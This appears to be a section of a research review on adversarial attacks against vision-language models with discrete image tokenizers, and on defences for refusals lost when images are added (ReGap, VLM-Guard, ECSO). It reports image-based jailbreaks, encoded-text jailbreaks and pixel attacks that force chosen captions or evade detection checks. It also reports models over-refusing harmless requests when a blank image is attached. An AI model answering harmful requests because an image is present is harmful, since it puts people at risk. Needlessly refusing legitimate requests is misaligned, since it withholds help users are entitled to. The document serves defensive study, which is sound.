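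Discrete tokens from fine codebooks now lose little accuracy on clean images. *AToken* (2025) reports 82.2% accuracy on ImageNet with discrete tokens, compared with 83.4% for SigLIP 2, which has a continuous encoder. In *PrimiTok* (2026), a tokenizer reached 69.8% and a version without quantisation reached 70.1%. But tokens that follow the encoder's output more closely will probably round away less of an attacker's perturbation.

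### FuseLIP and late fusion on clean inputs

Schlarmann, Croce and colleagues (2025) built FuseLIP, an early-fusion counterpart to CLIP that produces one embedding for an image, a text or a combination of the two. For example, the embedding of a portrait combined with the question "What color is the headband?" should be close to that of the word "Blue".

FuseLIP first converts the image into 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, using TiTok, a tokenizer trained only to compress and reconstruct ImageNet pictures. It then places the text tokens after the image tokens and processes the whole sequence in one transformer. Attention runs in both directions, so the image vectors can use information from the text in every layer, unlike in the models of Brown and colleagues. This makes FuseLIP a better test of whether text can help correct a corrupted image, although TiTok still processes the image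 without using the text.

For comparison, the team trained late-fusion models on the same data. These have separate image and text encoders and either add the two embeddings or merge them with a small transformer. The table gives accuracy for the larger versions of all three designs. In OI-Crop, the model receives a photograph and the name of an object and must choose the matching crop from ten. In OI-Pos, the photograph contains the object twice, and the text specifies the one on the left or the right. In the last task, the text describes a change to an image, such as a rotation, and the model must find the changed version.

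| Task | Late fusion, embeddings added | Late fusion, small transformer | FuseLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 25.4% | 28.8% | 32.7% |
| Visual questions | 17.0% | 16.8% | 19.8% |
| Retrieval | 23.8% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| OI-Crop | 63.2% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| OI-Pos | 47.3% | 48.9% | 68.9% |
| Finding the altered image | 67.1% | 78.1% | 94.2% |

FuseLIP's advantage is largest where the answer depends on the image's layout. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest that separate encoders discard much of this information before the text can affect what is kept. The smaller FuseLIP did less well and scored below the small late-fusion models in retrieval.

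To check whether the tokenizer explained the gains, the team also trained a late-fusion model whose image encoder received TiTok's tokens. On a smaller training set, this model scored 47.3% on OI-Pos, the ordinary late-fusion model scored 47.4% and FuseLIP scored 70.8%, so discrete tokens alone gave no benefit. Unlike the late-fusion models, FuseLIP was also trained to predict hidden tokens. Without this second task, it still scored 68.0%, so early fusion accounts for most of the gain.

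All of these models are small research systems. A SigLIP model trained for much longer scored 76.1% on ImageNet, more than twice FuseLIP's accuracy. FuseLIP also takes about a third longer to process an image-text pair than the late-fusion models of similar size, because its tokenizer and transformer run one after the other.

### Computing gradients through the rounding step

Vector quantisation masks gradients just as rounding pixel values does, so ordinary PGD is not a meaningful test of a discrete tokenizer's robustness.

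Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, avoided this problem with a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding step when it computes the gradient of the loss 𝓛:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{q_i}}$$

In the example with three entries, suppose the encoder's output is (1.8, 0.5) and the model uses A. The true gradient is zero, but the estimator calculates how the loss would change if A itself moved slightly. If moving A to the right would raise the loss, the attack pushes the encoder's output to the right, and after a few steps the output crosses into B's cell.

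Developers already use the same approximation to train tokenizers, since training also needs gradients to reach the encoder. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it to attack defences. It defeats JPEG compression, for example, which also rounds away small differences. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), this attack showed that the compression had helped only by hiding the gradient.

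Some developers still present the missing gradient as a defence. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Q-MLLM*, added two codebooks after CLIP's image encoder in a model like LLaVA. They report that the defence withstood every attempt of one gradient-based attack, even with no limit on the perturbation. They attribute this to quantisation, which stops the gradient and confines perturbations to a finite set of codes. Stopping the gradient makes harmful perturbations harder to search for, but does not show that they are rare. A defence that holds equally well at every perturbation size is also a warning sign of gradient masking, though not proof. Zhao and colleagues approximate the gradient through the codebooks during training, and an attacker with the weights could do the same.

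### FuseLIP and UniTok under attack

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked FuseLIP and UniTok end to end, computing gradients from the final answer back to the pixels. They used AutoAttack for classification and 100 steps of APGD for the two retrieval tasks. Both attacks used the straight-through estimator. Imagenette contains ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, and Caltech101 has photographs of about a hundred kinds of objects.

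| Model and task | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP, Imagenette | 93.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| FuseLIP, Caltech101 | 74.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FuseLIP, OI-Crop | 71.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| FuseLIP, OI-Pos | 69.2% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| **FuseLIP, average** | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| UniTok, Imagenette | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniTok, Caltech101 | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniTok, ImageNet | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
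| **UniTok, average** | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only OI-Crop and OI-Pos test early fusion directly, because in classification FuseLIP embeds the picture and the class captions separately and compares the results, as CLIP does. In OI-Pos, the text was intact and available to the image vectors in every layer of the transformer, yet accuracy fell from 69.2% to 5.4%, below the 26.6% a model would score by ignoring the picture and guessing. The text, like most questions about pictures, could not replace the corrupted visual information.

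UniTok's classification results test discrete tokens without early fusion, because the model compares its image features with the output of a separate text encoder. Quantisation gave no protection in this setup either. UniTok probably did not inherit the weakness from CLIP. *PrimiTok* cites an ImageNet accuracy of 70.8% for UniTok trained from scratch and 78.6% for a version that starts from CLIP's weights, and the 67.3% in the table is much closer to the first figure.

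The team also tried an attack that needs neither labels nor the rest of the model. It moves the encoder's outputs as far as possible from their clean values, before quantisation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \|h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x)\|_2^2$$

At ε = 2/255, this attack changed an average of 123 of the 128 tokens when it fooled the larger FuseLIP and 118 when it did not. Rounding therefore absorbed almost none of the perturbation. More surprisingly, FuseLIP could still answer correctly when more than nine in ten tokens had changed. Many of the new codebook entries may have had similar meanings to the old ones, or the transformer may have needed only a few intact tokens.

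An attack that changes as many tokens as possible is therefore not necessarily the most harmful. On Imagenette, the embedding attack left FuseLIP with 70.5% accuracy at 2/255, while AutoAttack left it with 2.6%. The embedding attack was weaker when it measured the distance after quantisation instead of before, leaving accuracy at 77.2%. The gradient was the same in both versions, but APGD also uses the loss value to decide which perturbation to keep, and using the value before quantisation led it to keep more harmful ones.

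### Adversarial training of the tokenizer alone

The same embedding attack can also produce training examples. Bhagwatkar and colleagues fine-tuned only the tokenizer's encoder. They extended FARE's loss from a single embedding to the whole sequence of vectors that the encoder produces before quantisation. The codebook and everything after it stayed fixed, so the new encoder could replace the old one directly. Training took one pass over ImageNet, with ten steps of APGD per image.

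The table shows average accuracy on the datasets above for each radius used in training.

| Training radius | FuseLIP, clean | FuseLIP, 2/255 | FuseLIP, 4/255 | UniTok, clean | UniTok, 2/255 | UniTok, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 74.6% | 52.1% | 27.0% | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| 8/255 | 72.2% | 55.2% | 38.3% | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
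| 12/255 | 68.1% | 55.3% | 40.0% | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% |
| 16/255 | 63.5% | 52.6% | 40.6% | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% |

Training at 4/255 lowers FuseLIP's clean accuracy by less than three points and raises its accuracy at 2/255 from 4.0% to 52.1%. Beyond 8/255, a larger radius helps little. Going from 8/255 to 16/255 raises FuseLIP's accuracy at 4/255 by 2.3 points but lowers its clean accuracy by 8.7 points and its accuracy at 2/255 by 2.6. For UniTok, training at 16/255 gives lower accuracy than training at 12/255 in all three columns. Accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a tokenizer that has lost too much detail also lowers accuracy under attack.

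FuseLIP's averages combine tasks with different chance levels. After training at 4/255, FuseLIP scored 24.6% on OI-Pos under an attack of the same size, slightly below chance. Training at 8/255 raised this to 35.6%, only nine points above chance. But on clean OI-Pos images, even the version trained at 16/255 scored 59.4%, compared with 48.9% for the better unhardened late-fusion model. A developer can therefore harden the tokenizer and keep part of the benefit of early fusion.

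UniTok's results provide no evidence that quantisation adds to the effect of adversarial training. On ImageNet, UniTok trained at 4/255 scored 66.9% on clean images and 10.5% under attack at ε = 4/255, while the FARE version of CLIP trained at the same radius scored 70.4% and 33.3%. Training UniTok at 8/255 raised its accuracy under attack only to 23.6% and lowered its clean accuracy to 58.3%. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in size and training data, and FARE was trained for two passes over ImageNet and UniTok for one.

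In principle, quantisation could still help a hardened encoder. If training keeps the encoder's output stable enough that each vector stays in its cell, the attacked image gets the same tokens as the clean one. *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience* (2019) reports this result for an encoder with a limit on how steeply its output can change. Images produced by an attack that approximated the missing gradient still received the same codes as the originals. The paper was testing its own defence, and the experiments with FuseLIP and UniTok do not show the same stability under their strongest attacks.

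### How the choice of attack changes the result

The embedding attack used in training gives a far more favourable picture of the hardened tokenizers than AutoAttack does. These are UniTok's results on ImageNet:

| Training radius | Clean | Embedding attack, ε = 4/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 66.9% | 62.5% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 58.3% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
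| 12/255 | 50.4% | 53.0% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 42.3% | 44.2% | 23.6% |

The tokenizer trained at 4/255 would seem almost immune if judged by the embedding attack alone. In three rows the attacked score is higher than the clean one, so the attack must have had almost no effect on these models, and the clean scores may come from a different set of images. The encoder was trained to resist exactly this attack, whereas AutoAttack searches for any perturbation that changes the final answer.

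The same problem affects the paper's analysis of tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the embedding attack changed no tokens for most of the hardened TiTok encoders. But AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the same encoders by 30 points or more at 4/255. It must have changed tokens to do so, because everything after the tokenizer depends only on them. The encoders' tokens are therefore stable only under the weaker embedding attack.

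The scores under AutoAttack may also be too high, because the straight-through gradient is only an approximation. This hardly matters for the original tokenizers, which already score at or near zero, but the hardened ones could be weaker than their scores indicate.

### Training the tokenizer for one task

A developer could instead train the tokenizer and a classifier together on labelled, perturbed images. With TiTok, this gave the best results on Imagenette, with 90.6% clean accuracy and 79.4% under attack at 2/255. With the resulting tokenizer in FuseLIP, however, clean accuracy on the two retrieval tasks fell from about 70% to 31.8% and 15.2%. Distinguishing ten classes requires little of the information in an image, and the training degraded the rest. TeCoA harms CLIP in a similar way, but less severely because it trains on 1,000 classes. Training the whole system also took 2.2 times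 as long per step as training only the tokenizer's encoder.

The tokenizer needs no labels, so it can be trained on any collection of images. The paper states that CC3M, a web dataset almost three times as large as ImageNet, gave slightly better results, but the table behind this claim appears to compare the smaller FuseLIP trained on ImageNet with the larger one trained on CC3M. The appendix compares models of the same size, and there CC3M's more varied images brought no improvement. The larger FuseLIP averaged 72.2% clean and 38.3% at 4/255 when trained on ImageNet, and 70.3% and 37.8% when trained on CC3M.

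### Question answering and captions

Ma and colleagues also connected UniTok to Meta's language model Llama-2-7B to make UniTok-MLLM, which processes image tokens and text in one sequence and can generate both. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested UniTok-MLLM on three sets of questions about images. Their attack combined APGD against the correct answer with two targeted attacks meant to make the model answer "maybe" or "word".

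| Training radius of the tokenizer | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| 4/255 | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
| 12/255 | 57.5% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% |

The language model never trained on attacked images, so the improvement comes from the tokenizer alone. The results again level off after 8/255. Even training at 4/255 lowers the score on clean images by 4.4 points, a larger drop than in classification. Clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, but by only one point on GQA, which asks about objects and how they relate to one another.

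The original model still answered a few questions correctly under attack, but this is weak evidence that the text protected it, because a language model can guess some answers from the question alone. On VQAv2 at 4/255, accuracy was 38.1% under the attack on the tokenizer's embeddings, which does not target the answer, and 8.5% under the attack on the answer. An attacker who can compute gradients through the language model can therefore also make most of these guesses wrong.

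For captions, the paper gives examples but no scores. In one test, the attacker changed a photograph by at most 4/255 so that its embeddings resembled those of a different picture. With the original tokenizer, the model described a bowl of fruit as a Samoyed dog and a train as a panda in a zoo. In another, the attacker used gradients through the language model to make it produce a chosen sentence, such as a request to transfer money to a bank account, and this worked with the original tokenizer. With the tokenizer trained at 8/255, the captions still described the photographs. The paper shows only three examples for each test, too few to estimate how often such attacks would succeed.

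The attack with a second picture requires access only to the tokenizer, so a public tokenizer exposes the commercial models built on it, just as a public encoder does. It would probably work less well if the developer had fine-tuned the tokenizer privately.

Discrete tokenizers may also help detect attacks, because a decoder can turn the tokens back into a picture. When an attack on UniTok was designed only to change the label, the reconstructed picture still resembled the original and the model classified it correctly. A system could therefore classify both the input and its reconstruction, and reject the input if the answers differ. However, the attack on the embeddings also changed the reconstruction, and the model misclassified both pictures. An attacker who knew about the check could use the embedding attack to evade it.

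Rando and colleagues found in 2024 that early fusion did not by itself prevent image-based jailbreaks of Chameleon, in which a picture leads the model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

### The missing separate-encoder comparison

The experiments show that models with discrete tokens and early fusion are easy to attack. They do not show whether these models are easier or harder to attack than comparable models with separate encoders, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not attack a separate-encoder model trained on the same data. The original CLIP is not a fair comparison for FuseLIP, since it had far more training data and much higher clean accuracy. The study also did not vary the codebook size, so it cannot show whether coarser rounding would protect a model better.

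The late-fusion models from the *FuseLIP* paper would allow a much better test. Schlarmann and colleagues trained three models of similar size on the same images and texts: one with a continuous image encoder and late fusion, one with TiTok's tokens and late fusion, and FuseLIP itself, with TiTok's tokens and early fusion. Suppose all three were attacked end to end, with the same number of steps and a straight-through estimator where needed. Any difference between the two late-fusion models would come mainly from the discrete tokens, and any difference between the two TiTok models would come mainly from the point of fusion. For the second comparison to be fair, FuseLIP would have to be trained without its hidden-token task.

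FuseLIP already scores close to zero at a radius of 2/255, and if the other models did too, the test could not reveal a difference between them. Smaller radii would help, as would comparing hardened versions of the models. The two models that use TiTok could share one adversarially trained tokenizer, so that they would differ only in how they process its tokens.

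## Keeping a language model's refusals when images are added

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Some models start to answer these requests once developers add an image encoder, even when the picture is blank or unrelated to the request. A pixel perturbation makes a model misread a picture, whereas a model that has lost its refusals may read the picture correctly and still answer a request it should refuse. Because these are different failures, a defence can fix one without fixing the other.

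*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) measures the loss of refusals on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful questions paired with harmless photographs. The questions make sense without the photographs. The table gives the share of answers that were unsafe for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

| Input | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
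|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Question and a caption of the photograph | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Question and the photograph | 61.5% | 31.8% |
| Question and a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% |

A blank image weakened the models' refusals about as much as a photograph did, so the picture's content cannot be the main cause. When Liu and colleagues plotted the models' internal vectors, inputs with an image and inputs without one formed separate clusters. They argue that the language model learned to refuse inputs in the region that text occupies, and that this training does not carry over to the region that images occupy.

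Another common explanation, discussed in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is that safety training includes too few harmful requests with images. Tests by Liu and colleagues support this explanation too. Fine-tuning the smaller LLaVA on a safety dataset with images cut unsafe answers from 61.5% to 2.0% or less and hardly changed its score on science questions. But collecting such data is expensive, so researchers have looked for design changes that restore the refusals a model already learned from text. Some of these changes bring the image vectors closer to the text vectors, and others keep the image away from the step that generates the answer.

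### ReGap and the modality gap

ReGap belongs to the first group. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, began by measuring the modality gap, the distance between the regions that image and text vectors occupy. They used an existing measure, the modality integration rate (MIR). In each layer k, it compares the image vectors f_k^v with the text vectors f_k^t:

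$$\mathrm{MIR} = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{FID}\big(\omega(\alpha_k f_k^v),\,\omega(\alpha_k f_k^t)\big)$$

The factor α_k scales the vectors so that the text vectors have an average length of 1, and ω removes outliers. FID, the Fréchet distance, is large when the two sets differ in their means or in how their values vary.

The team compared MIR with the share of unsafe answers to 750 harmful prompts from HADES, a jailbreak benchmark, each paired with a related photograph. Models with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 for the gap after fine-tuning and 0.78 after pretraining. The two gaps correlated at 0.93, which suggests that the gap arises in pretraining and persists.

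These correlations come from only a few models. With five models, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of 0.71 or stronger, in either direction, about 18% of the time. Several of the models are also versions of LLaVA. The larger LLaVA has a smaller gap than the smaller one and gave fewer unsafe answers in the VLSafe tests, so model size could explain part of the pattern.

ReGap intervenes in LLaVA's pretraining, when only the projector learns. MIR itself is too slow and numerically unstable to use as a training loss. Yang and colleagues instead added the average squared distance between the m image vectors v_a and the n caption vectors t_b, measured where they enter the language model:

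$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pre}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|v_a-t_b\|_2^2$$

𝓛_pre is the ordinary captioning loss. The team set the weight α early in training to give the two terms a similar size. The method needs no harmful examples and adds no computation when the finished model runs.

The next table gives the share of unsafe answers from a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA. For comparison, the "text only" column gives the share from the language model Vicuna without any image.

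| Test | Text only | LLaVA | LLaVA with ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, related photographs | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| HADES, generated pictures | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| HADES, perturbed pictures | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 2.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench, words in the picture | 2.6% | 30.4% | 25.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
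| FigStep, request written in the picture | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| **Average** | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

ReGap recovered about 15% of the difference between LLaVA and the text-only model. Most of the gain came from HADES, where the harmful request is in the text. On FigStep, where the picture contains the request, ReGap made almost no difference.

Performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from an average of 47.1 to 46.5 across ten benchmarks. The paper reports averages of 49.6 and 48.5, which do not match its individual scores. Eight of the ten scores fell, and TextVQA fell the most, from 58.2 to 55.6.

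The gains were larger on two other models. The average share of unsafe answers fell from 39.5% to 30.6% for ShareGPT4V and, on HADES alone, from 54.4% to 30.1% for MiniGPT-4. But this MiniGPT-4 could not follow the instructions in the other two safety benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues tested ordinary tasks only on LLaVA. They checked by hand that the HADES answers were reasonable, but MiniGPT-4 may still have lost some ability that they did not measure.

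### Whether the gap causes the loss of refusals

ReGap is better evidence of a cause than the correlations, because the team changed the training and unsafe answers fell. But the added loss changes more than the gap. With v̄ and t̄ as the mean image and caption vectors, it equals

$$\|\bar v-\bar t\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a}\|v_a-\bar v\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\|t_b-\bar t\|^2$$

The first term is the gap between the means. The second is the variation among the vectors of a single picture, which distinguishes one part of the picture from another. The third cannot change, because the word vectors stay fixed in pretraining. ReGap therefore also pushes the vectors of each picture together. The model might refuse more often only because the picture has less influence on it. An experimenter could test this by training a control model with less variation but the same gap.

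Some of the paper's other results are also hard to explain if the gap is the main cause. The appendix gives an MIR of 1.85 for the team's own model after fine-tuning and 2.53 for ShareGPT4V. Yet on HADES photographs, LLaVA with ReGap gave unsafe answers 52.0% of the time, compared with 47.2% for ShareGPT4V. MoCa, a method that aligns image and text in every layer, lowered LLaVA's average by only 2.4 points. Training the encoder and language model together from the start is not a reliable fix either, since early fusion alone did not prevent image-based jailbreaks of Chameleon.

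Guo and colleagues ran a more specific test on models that process images, audio and text. (They also call their method ReGap, although it has no connection with the pretraining method.) From harmful text requests, they calculated a refusal direction r, the average internal vector for requests that the model refused minus the average for requests that it answered. They then calculated the average shift g_raw between a text request and the same request in another form, such as an image, and removed the part that lies along r:

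$$g = g_{\mathrm{raw}} - \frac{g_{\mathrm{raw}}^{\top} r}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

Subtracting a multiple of g from the model's internal vectors generally lowered attack success, meaning the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The subtraction does not move the vectors along r, so it adds no refusal signal at the layer where it is applied. Later layers still moved harmful requests towards refusal, much more strongly than harmless ones. This is good evidence that the shift contributes to the loss of refusals in these models, but it is not conclusive, because refusal may also depend on other directions, which g could overlap with.

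Subtracting too much of g damaged general ability, so the full method adjusts how much it subtracts for each input. It reduced average attack success on Omni-SafetyBench from 65.7% to 20.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 64.1% to 27.8% for MiniCPM-o-4.5. The team had estimated g from other examples in the same benchmark. On MM-SafetyBench, the method reduced attack success from 76.8% to 14.2% for the Qwen model, but only from 69.8% to 65.4% for MiniCPM.

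### VLM-Guard: correcting the model at inference

*VLM-GUARD* (2025) also blames the modality gap, but leaves the model's training alone and changes its internal vectors while it runs. The method first compares how the language model represents harmful and harmless text questions. From 64 questions of each kind, it extracts the main directions in which the two differ, which form the rows of a matrix V. For a new question, with h(q) as the vector of its last token, it changes the vector h of every token in selected layers:

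$$h^{*} = h + \alpha\, g\; h(q)V^{\top}V$$

The gate g is 1 if h(q) points towards the harmful side and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength. When g is 1, VLM-Guard strengthens the signal of harmfulness already in the model's vectors, which should lead to a refusal. The paper also describes removing the same component from the vectors, but its formulas don't make clear how the two steps combine.

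The test used LLaVA-1.5-7B and 100 harmful instructions per row. The middle column shows the effect of a prompt that only reminds the model to respond responsibly.

| Harmful instructions | No defence | Reminder in the prompt | VLM-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15% | 12% | 4% |
| With a blank image | 34% | 32% | 6% |
| Text only, with a jailbreak prompt | 42% | 38% | 6% |
| Jailbreak prompt and a blank image | 46% | 41% | 7% |
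| Instructions that need the picture | 72% | 10% | 6% |

VLM-Guard also lowers attack success on text alone, so it does more than undo the effect of the image. These results give little evidence about whether the gap was the cause, but they show that the model still carries a usable signal of harm when an image is present. On instructions that need the image, the reminder did nearly as well as VLM-Guard.

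The reductions are far larger than those from the pretraining version of ReGap, but the two papers use different prompts and judges. VLM-Guard also needs labelled questions and access to the model's internal vectors whenever it runs. The only quality measure in its results table is perplexity, which indicates whether the text is fluent. A refusal of a harmless question is also fluent, so the table cannot show how often the gate activates by mistake.

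*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that refusal directions taken from text also work on images, but that misalignment between image and text vectors leads to refusals of safe inputs. Its method re-centres the vectors before steering them, but a small amount of over-refusal remained.

### ECSO: answering from a caption

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, took the opposite approach and removed the image when it seemed to lead to an unsafe answer. Their method, ECSO, builds on two observations. First, four of five vision-language models answered most harmful questions when an image was present, but the models' answers were almost all harmless without it. Second, the models could recognise their own unsafe answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 of its own answers, half safe and half unsafe, and the presence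 of the image made little difference.

ECSO requires no training and works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question with the image, as usual.
2. The model receives its own answer and judges whether it is harmful. If not, the user gets that answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption of the image with the question in view, so that the caption includes what the question needs.
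4. The model answers again from the question and the caption alone, with an instruction to be "HARMLESS and ETHICAL".

The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to harmful requests that were harmless. The MM-SafetyBench figures cover the eight of the benchmark's 13 categories on which text-only models perform reasonably well.

| Source of the harmful content | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
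|---|---|---|
| Generated picture (MM-SafetyBench) | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Words in the picture (MM-SafetyBench) | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| Both (MM-SafetyBench) | 48.8% | 86.4% |
| The question (VLSafe) | 20.5% | 91.8% |

The paper prints 31.7% and 32.1% instead of 48.1% and 48.8%, but the higher figures match its results for individual categories and its reported gains.

Gou and colleagues' test only partly supports their claim that leaving the image out of the last step is the key to safer answers. On VLSafe, 91.8% of answers were harmless without the image, and 85.6% were still harmless when the model kept the image alongside the caption, so most of the gain must come from the self-check, the caption and the instruction to be harmless. Keeping the image reduced safety more on MM-SafetyBench, where the picture itself contains the harmful content.

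The caption leaves out most of the picture. It may omit the positions of objects, small print or the exact values in a chart, and the model has no further access to the image. In one of the paper's examples, a question depends on the positions of two elephants. The model answers correctly when the caption is written for that question and mentions the positions, but incorrectly when a general caption omits them.

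Average scores on ordinary benchmarks barely show this loss because ECSO rarely reaches the caption step there. On MMBench, a general test of visual ability, LLaVA wrongly flagged 1.2% of its answers and its score fell from 64.6 to 64.2. ShareGPT4V flagged 4.2% and Qwen-VL-Chat 2.9%, and their scores fell by 0.4 and 0.6 points. If the captions caused the whole drop, a net change of about a tenth to a third of the flagged questions went from right to wrong. The loss could matter more for a hospital or a police archive, where harmless questions about disturbing pictures are common and the self-check would probably raise more false alarms.

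### The 2026 experiment with irrelevant images

ECSO's caption step is designed for inputs that include an image, which it removes. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) tested the defence on harmful requests sent as text only. An encoder had rewritten each request in an unusual form, such as code or formal logic, so that the model's safety training would be less likely to recognise it. The researchers then sent the same text with a fixed image unrelated to the request.

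On text alone, ECSO had almost no effect. Attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 83% with and without it. When the unrelated image was added, attack success under ECSO fell to 10%. Without ECSO, adding the image changed attack success by only −9 to +1 percentage points across the study's five commercial models. The table gives results under ECSO for four of them, and its last two columns show how many of 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics the models refused.

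| Model | Attack success, text only | Attack success, with image | Harmless requests refused, text only | Harmless requests refused, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 10% | 11% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 32% | 21% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 41% | 3% | 63% |

The attack figures are for requests written as code, except for Claude's, which are for requests written in formal logic. Anthropic's filter had already blocked most of the code requests.

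Zhang, Guan and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that caption-based defences take a different path whenever an image is present, whatever it shows. A blank canvas worked about as well as the original image, which supports this, and the effect also appeared in three open models without any outside filter. The second is that the models may have their own safety behaviour for requests that appear in the picture instead of the text. Without any defence, attack success on Flash-Lite fell from 54% to 34% when the encoded text was turned into a picture. The researchers call the second hypothesis more tentative.

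They say they cannot confirm the first hypothesis because the commercial models are closed. But ECSO is a series of prompts that the defender sends, so logging which steps ran in each condition would test much of the hypothesis. If text-only requests skipped the self-check, the experiment would mostly have compared ECSO switched off with ECSO switched on. In that case, a developer could run the check on every request and leave out the irrelevant image.

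That would also avoid the image's main drawback, which is that it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The team tried attaching the image only when a small detector classified the text as encoded. This brought refusals of harmless requests back to about their normal level, but the detector caught only 12% to 16% of the requests in formal logic, so most of the protection against those requests disappeared.

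The researchers present the result as an observation about how parts of a system interact, and warn that it is not a robust defence. They tested attacks designed against ECSO on one model, using two methods and 50 requests. The stronger method raised attack success on code requests from 6% to 24%, still well below the 78% without a defence. They did not test an attacker who puts the encoded request into the image itself. Four automated judges disagreed by a factor of two to four on how many of the code answers were harmful, but all found an effect in the same direction.

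### Models that refuse more with an image

The high refusal rates in the August experiment conflict with the premise of this line of work, that images weaken refusals. A follow-up that used no defence, *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), compared neutral requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and harmful requests, each with and without a blank image.

| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests refused, no image | With blank image | Harmful requests answered, no image | With blank image |
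|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% | 14% | 13% |

On neutral requests, refusals rose by at most two points in three of the four models. The image therefore seems to lower the threshold for treating a request as dangerous. The same kind of image had the opposite effect on Pixtral 12B, an open model, which answered 81% of harmful requests, up from 48%. *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025) likewise reports that the effect of a blank image depends closely on the model.

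Irrelevant properties of an image also affected how often models refused. Flash-Lite refused 22 percentage points more often with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 16 points more often with a large blank canvas than with a small one. A cautious developer might want a model to be stricter with images if dangerous requests more often come with one, but that would not justify differences based on a canvas's color or size.

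Some models become stricter when images are added, which a modality gap that only weakens refusals cannot explain. Newer safety training may have taught some of them to associate images with risk, though experiments on closed models cannot establish this. A developer who adds ReGap, VLM-Guard or ECSO to such a model could be correcting a weakness it does not have, so tests should include both harmless and harmful requests with images.

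### Refusals and perturbed pixels

Of the results above, only the row for perturbed pictures in ReGap's table tests pixel perturbations. ReGap lowered the rate of unsafe answers in that test from 59.1% to 48.0%. The hardened FARE encoder alone lowered it to 44.9%, and the two together lowered it to 32.9%. But LLaVA without a defence gave more unsafe answers with ordinary related photographs (68.3%) than with the perturbed pictures. An attacker who started from those photographs could have achieved at least that rate, so the perturbations were far from the worst case. Even this test measures only whether the model refuses, not whether it still describes a perturbed picture correctly.

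The safety tests of VLM-Guard, ECSO and irrelevant images included no pixel perturbations, so their results concern only refusals. ECSO is unlikely to help a model that misidentifies a perturbed picture, because its caption relies on the same image encoder. If a perturbation makes the encoder represent a dog as a car, the caption will probably mention a car, and the final answer will repeat the error.

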